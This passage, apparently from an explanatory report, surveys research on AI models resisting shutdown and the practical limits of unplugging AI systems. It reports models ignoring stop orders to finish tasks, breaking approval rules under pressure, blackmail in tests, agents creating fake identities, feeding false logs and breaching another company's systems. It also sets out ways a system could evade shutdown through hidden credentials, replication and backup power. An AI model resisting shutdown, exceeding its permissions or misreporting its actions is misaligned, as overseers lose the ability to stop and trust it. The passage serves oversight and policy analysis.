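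Models that disobeyed often cited unfinished work. In about a quarter of the disobedient responses on SWE-chat, the model gave priority to the task, and in another 8 percent it said it was nearly done. After a warning that it was running out of its text budget and must stop at once, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix". But about half of the disobedient responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. In all three collections, disobedience was lowest when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This is what we would expect if models disobeyed in order to finish the task, since cancellation leaves nothing to finish. However, the cancellation message was also the only one of the six that didn't tell the agent to stop, which weakens this evidence.

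A habit of finishing tasks should also show up when the obstacle is something other than shutdown. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with jobs that an agent couldn't complete without breaking a written rule. In one, the agent had to release software, but nobody had given the required approval. The agent could always stop and report the problem. Across four models, agents broke the rule 29 percent of the time. When the researchers told the agents to see the job through and repeated the message whenever they tried to stop, the figure rose to 58 percent.

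Because no shutdown was involved, the results show that pressure to finish can make a model override a restriction that has nothing to do with its survival. But the pressure came from prompts, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it works the same way as persistence that a model acquires in training. They also found that supervision made little difference unless the supervisor asked questions. Among the three models with public weights, the rate under the extra pressure was 69 percent with no user present, 65 percent with a user who said to carry on because they trusted the agent, and 42 percent with a user who kept asking the agent to justify what it had just done.

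Anthropic's own researchers favour an explanation of the blackmail that is closer to imitation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat, with no practice at using tools. They think the model took the blackmail test's prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. In a related test, where the model could sabotage research, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

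They then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This fits the imitation account, but the new material might have improved the model's values whatever had caused the blackmail. The researchers considered whether rewards in other parts of its training were to blame, and rejected this because the model's behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. Their evidence covers only the blackmail scenario, and stories about threatened AIs are a less natural explanation for a coding agent that ignores a message about its budget.

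Models might imitate more than science fiction. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that human data might have given the models an instinct to protect others. If so, operators who rely on one AI to help shut down another can't assume it will cooperate.

The remaining dispute is about how much a habit of completing tasks differs from instrumental reasoning. In all of these tests, the model got its goal from its instructions or the scenario. Optimists infer that people can also instruct it to put accepting shutdown ahead of its task, and they expect better models to follow that instruction more reliably. Pessimists answer that a model can be dangerous without a lasting goal of its own, because it can work out in each new session that staying on would help with its task. They accept that an instruction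 can suppress one known behaviour, but argue that nobody can list in advance every harmful action that might help with a task.

Researchers could help settle this by training a goal into a model and then ordering a shutdown with no conflicting instructions. If the model resisted, ambiguous instructions could not be the reason. Biyani and colleagues propose a similar experiment using models deliberately trained to misbehave.

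### From disobedience to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that the maths experiment gives some support to the claim that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones will too unless somebody intervenes. He denies that it tells us much about situations where carrying on would be catastrophic, for four reasons:

1. The models were not doing anything that could cause a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
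2. It was one study of one task.
3. The problem lay largely with Grok 4, which researchers already considered unusually risky, and not with the other twelve models.
4. Further clarification removed the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested.

Newer evidence has weakened his complaint about relying on one study. *ShutdownMod* covers 150 tasks and sessions and found some disobedience in every model, though mostly at low rates. It also suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to Grok, since Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient models and Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi were the least obedient. The two experiments are too different to show that xAI fixed whatever was wrong with Grok 4.

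His point about clear instructions helps operators only if they know what to write and write it before the emergency. Grok 4 still resisted most of the time when given the wording that worked on o3 and GPT-5. The effects of training also may not carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after training on scenarios like the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models trained on broader material.

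The lack of serious harm in the experiments is the hardest of the four to answer. A model that won't abandon a maths quiz might stop at once if it learned that it was hurting people. It might also resist harder if it had a more important task. Giving a model the power to cause a catastrophe would be too dangerous, so nobody has tested either possibility that way, and any prediction is an extrapolation.

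But the unplugging objection also makes a prediction, usually that AI systems would not resist shutdown at all. Harris thought a program would need a motive to survive in order to resist. Nobody set out to give o3 that motive, yet it resisted in most runs when it had a few maths problems left to solve. Uther's more careful claim, that an off switch would work "in most cases", fits the results better. The models in *ShutdownMod* disobeyed only about 2 percent of the time, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could stop somebody from cutting the power.

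## Whether people could cut the power in practice

The theorems assume a working button and a person ready to press it, and most of the experiments show what models do after receiving an order to stop. In practice, somebody has to notice the danger, find the computers and be willing to switch them off. Each of these can be difficult even if the machine doesn't resist.

### When unplugging works

Unplugging works when people know where a system is running, it hasn't spread, and its owner wants to stop it. Summer Yue's email agent met these conditions. So did the agents that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing in July 2026. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, they took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created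 fake identities to win approval, but a human maintainer rejected the code. After detecting unusual data transfers on 28 July, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

Sceptics can fairly count this as a success, since agents that could invent false identities still stopped when people shut down their runs. But the institute controlled the machines, had itself given the agents internet access, and lost little by ending a test. A company would lose more by stopping a product that customers were paying for.

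### Six steps to a power cut

A white paper by Colgan and colleagues, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published on 28 October 2026, sets out six steps American authorities could take if the people in charge of an AI system didn't stop it. Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
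| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and shared data centres | Many companies have to act, one missed connection matters, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
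| 6. Cut the data centre off from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates extra accounts for itself, demands payments disguised as consulting fees, and gives the firm false logs. The agent's actions cause the first two steps to fail, and the third fails because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware it runs on.

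The white paper concludes that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could currently cut power to such a system lawfully and fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time.

This conclusion covers only the law in a fairly serious case. Colgan and colleagues accept that if civilisation were at stake, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. That supports the sceptics, but those officials would still have to find the right building and deal with its backup power.

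In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after their grid connections failed. Even a brief dip in voltage may cause a data centre to switch automatically to its own generators. The certification company AI CERTs links this behaviour to an event on 10 July 2024, when 1,500 megawatts of demand suddenly dropped off the grid that serves the eastern United States. If people tried to stop an AI by cutting its grid connection, the computers might keep running until somebody turned off the generators too. That would require the operator's help or a way into the building, and the authorities already had neither at the fourth step.

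The white paper covers only American authority over sites where leading American models run. These are harder to find than training sites, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can be done in smaller, less visible places. Colgan and colleagues also leave out agents that can quickly set themselves up elsewhere, though they say some already seem able to move to almost any device. If an agent can do this before people detect it and issue an order, they write, "pulling the plug is unlikely to work".

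Vermeer, who called a global cutoff almost impossible, has examined three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, shutting down the whole internet, and deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The first two would also disable much of what people were trying to protect, the problem Shalizi raised in 1994 when he mentioned nuking the machines.

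In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that for the second kind, people need to invest immediately in making their systems harder for an AI to attack. A plan that begins with switching the machine off would not work in those incidents.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

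Six properties can make a system hard to unplug: speed, redundancy, dependence, imperceptibility, replication and defences. Each can help a machine resist shutdown, but the first three can make unplugging hard even if the machine does nothing to resist.

Operators who need an hour to respond cannot stop a system that does its damage in ten minutes, even if it would have shut down as soon as they told it to. Engineers also deliberately build in redundancy, which gives people more machines to find and switch off.

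Customers, employees and patients who depend on an AI may oppose shutting it down, as may the reluctant owners Tyler worried about. People can also depend on an AI emotionally, and those who come to think of it as a friend or partner may defend it even if it has never asked them to. The simpler substitutes that Conscious Entities recommended wouldn't do much for someone who felt they were losing a friend.

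People may fail to notice that a machine is dangerous, or it may be copied many times, whether or not it resists being shut down. A machine might conceal its aims, but people can also misjudge one that hides nothing, because they can't yet reliably read a neural network's goals from its inner workings. Several systems that each look harmless may do damage only in combination. A program might copy itself to escape, or people might copy it because it is useful. Either way, delay can leave more copies to shut down. If the number of copies doubled every day, a single program would become 8 after three days and 1,024 after ten.

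Defences against shutdown, such as weapons, hacking and propaganda, usually require the machine to do something, although a company's lawyers can go to court to keep its product running. Even a machine that is perfectly neutral about shutdown, like the agent Thornley wants to build, could be fast, widely copied, badly understood and too useful for people to give up.

### Noticing in time and knowing what to stop

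In the institute's test, people acted within an hour of detecting something odd. OpenAI took much longer to notice the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, six days after the breach ended. Russell told the newspaper's conference that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

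Nobody knew there was anything to switch off, so a better switch would not have prevented the breach. These were research models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products. OpenAI also says its present monitoring would have caught the agents before the breach, which is encouraging, but that claim is about agents whose behaviour the company has already studied.

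Once people notice a problem, they also have to know what to stop. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in guidance issued in August that an emergency control may have to restrict network access and break the link between agents and the computers running their models, as well as stopping the agents' own processes.

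Eurasia Review describes a military version of this problem. An officer suspends an AI's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order, but a second agent that the AI had put to work keeps changing deliveries through another service. This can happen without either agent defying anyone, because the second may never have received the order, much like the forty firms that Tyler's gold-mining machine had hired.

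### Laws that would require a switch

In 2026, American politicians proposed requiring developers to install shutdown controls and letting governments order their use. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down completely.

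Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after an incident. Hiding its actions from a monitor or interfering with a shutdown order would count as an incident, even if the system had hurt no one. The company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime, and the government would check that it had, by inspecting the site if necessary. The bill would also require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

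A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold. But a company earning $10 billion a year from its model takes in about $27 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than stopping. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argued that companies could also have a commercial incentive to be able to stop, because developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. This is plausible when customers are choosing a product, but it gives a company no reason to shut the product down once customers depend on it.

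The bill would probably not cover the firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, because a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the agent. The developer might earn that much but has no control over the agent. The Secretary could change the definitions to include smaller firms, but only before the emergency.

The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the law didn't apply. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents broke into another company.

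Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It asked officials to report by 16 November on whether the state could require a "kill switch" for leading models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it worked. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted that the order did not itself require companies to install one. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

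The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that companies develop independently verified shutdown procedures and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. An order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

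Colgan and colleagues complained in October that policy proposals focused on who should decide to stop a system and neglected how to stop it. California's recommendations, published three weeks later, partly address this. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, companies would have to work out with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent testers would check that models couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers.

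The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. If the deadline ran from the day OpenAI detected suspicious activity, a report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due by 21 July under the 48-hour limit and by 3 August under the federal bill's 15-day limit. Faster reports would help officials limit further damage, but both deadlines start only when the company becomes aware of an incident.

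None of this is law yet. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* notes that California's legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December. The state's experts concede that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable even if legislators adopted every recommendation. California could order a developer to stop running a model on its own computers, but the order would not switch off a copy that somebody had already downloaded.
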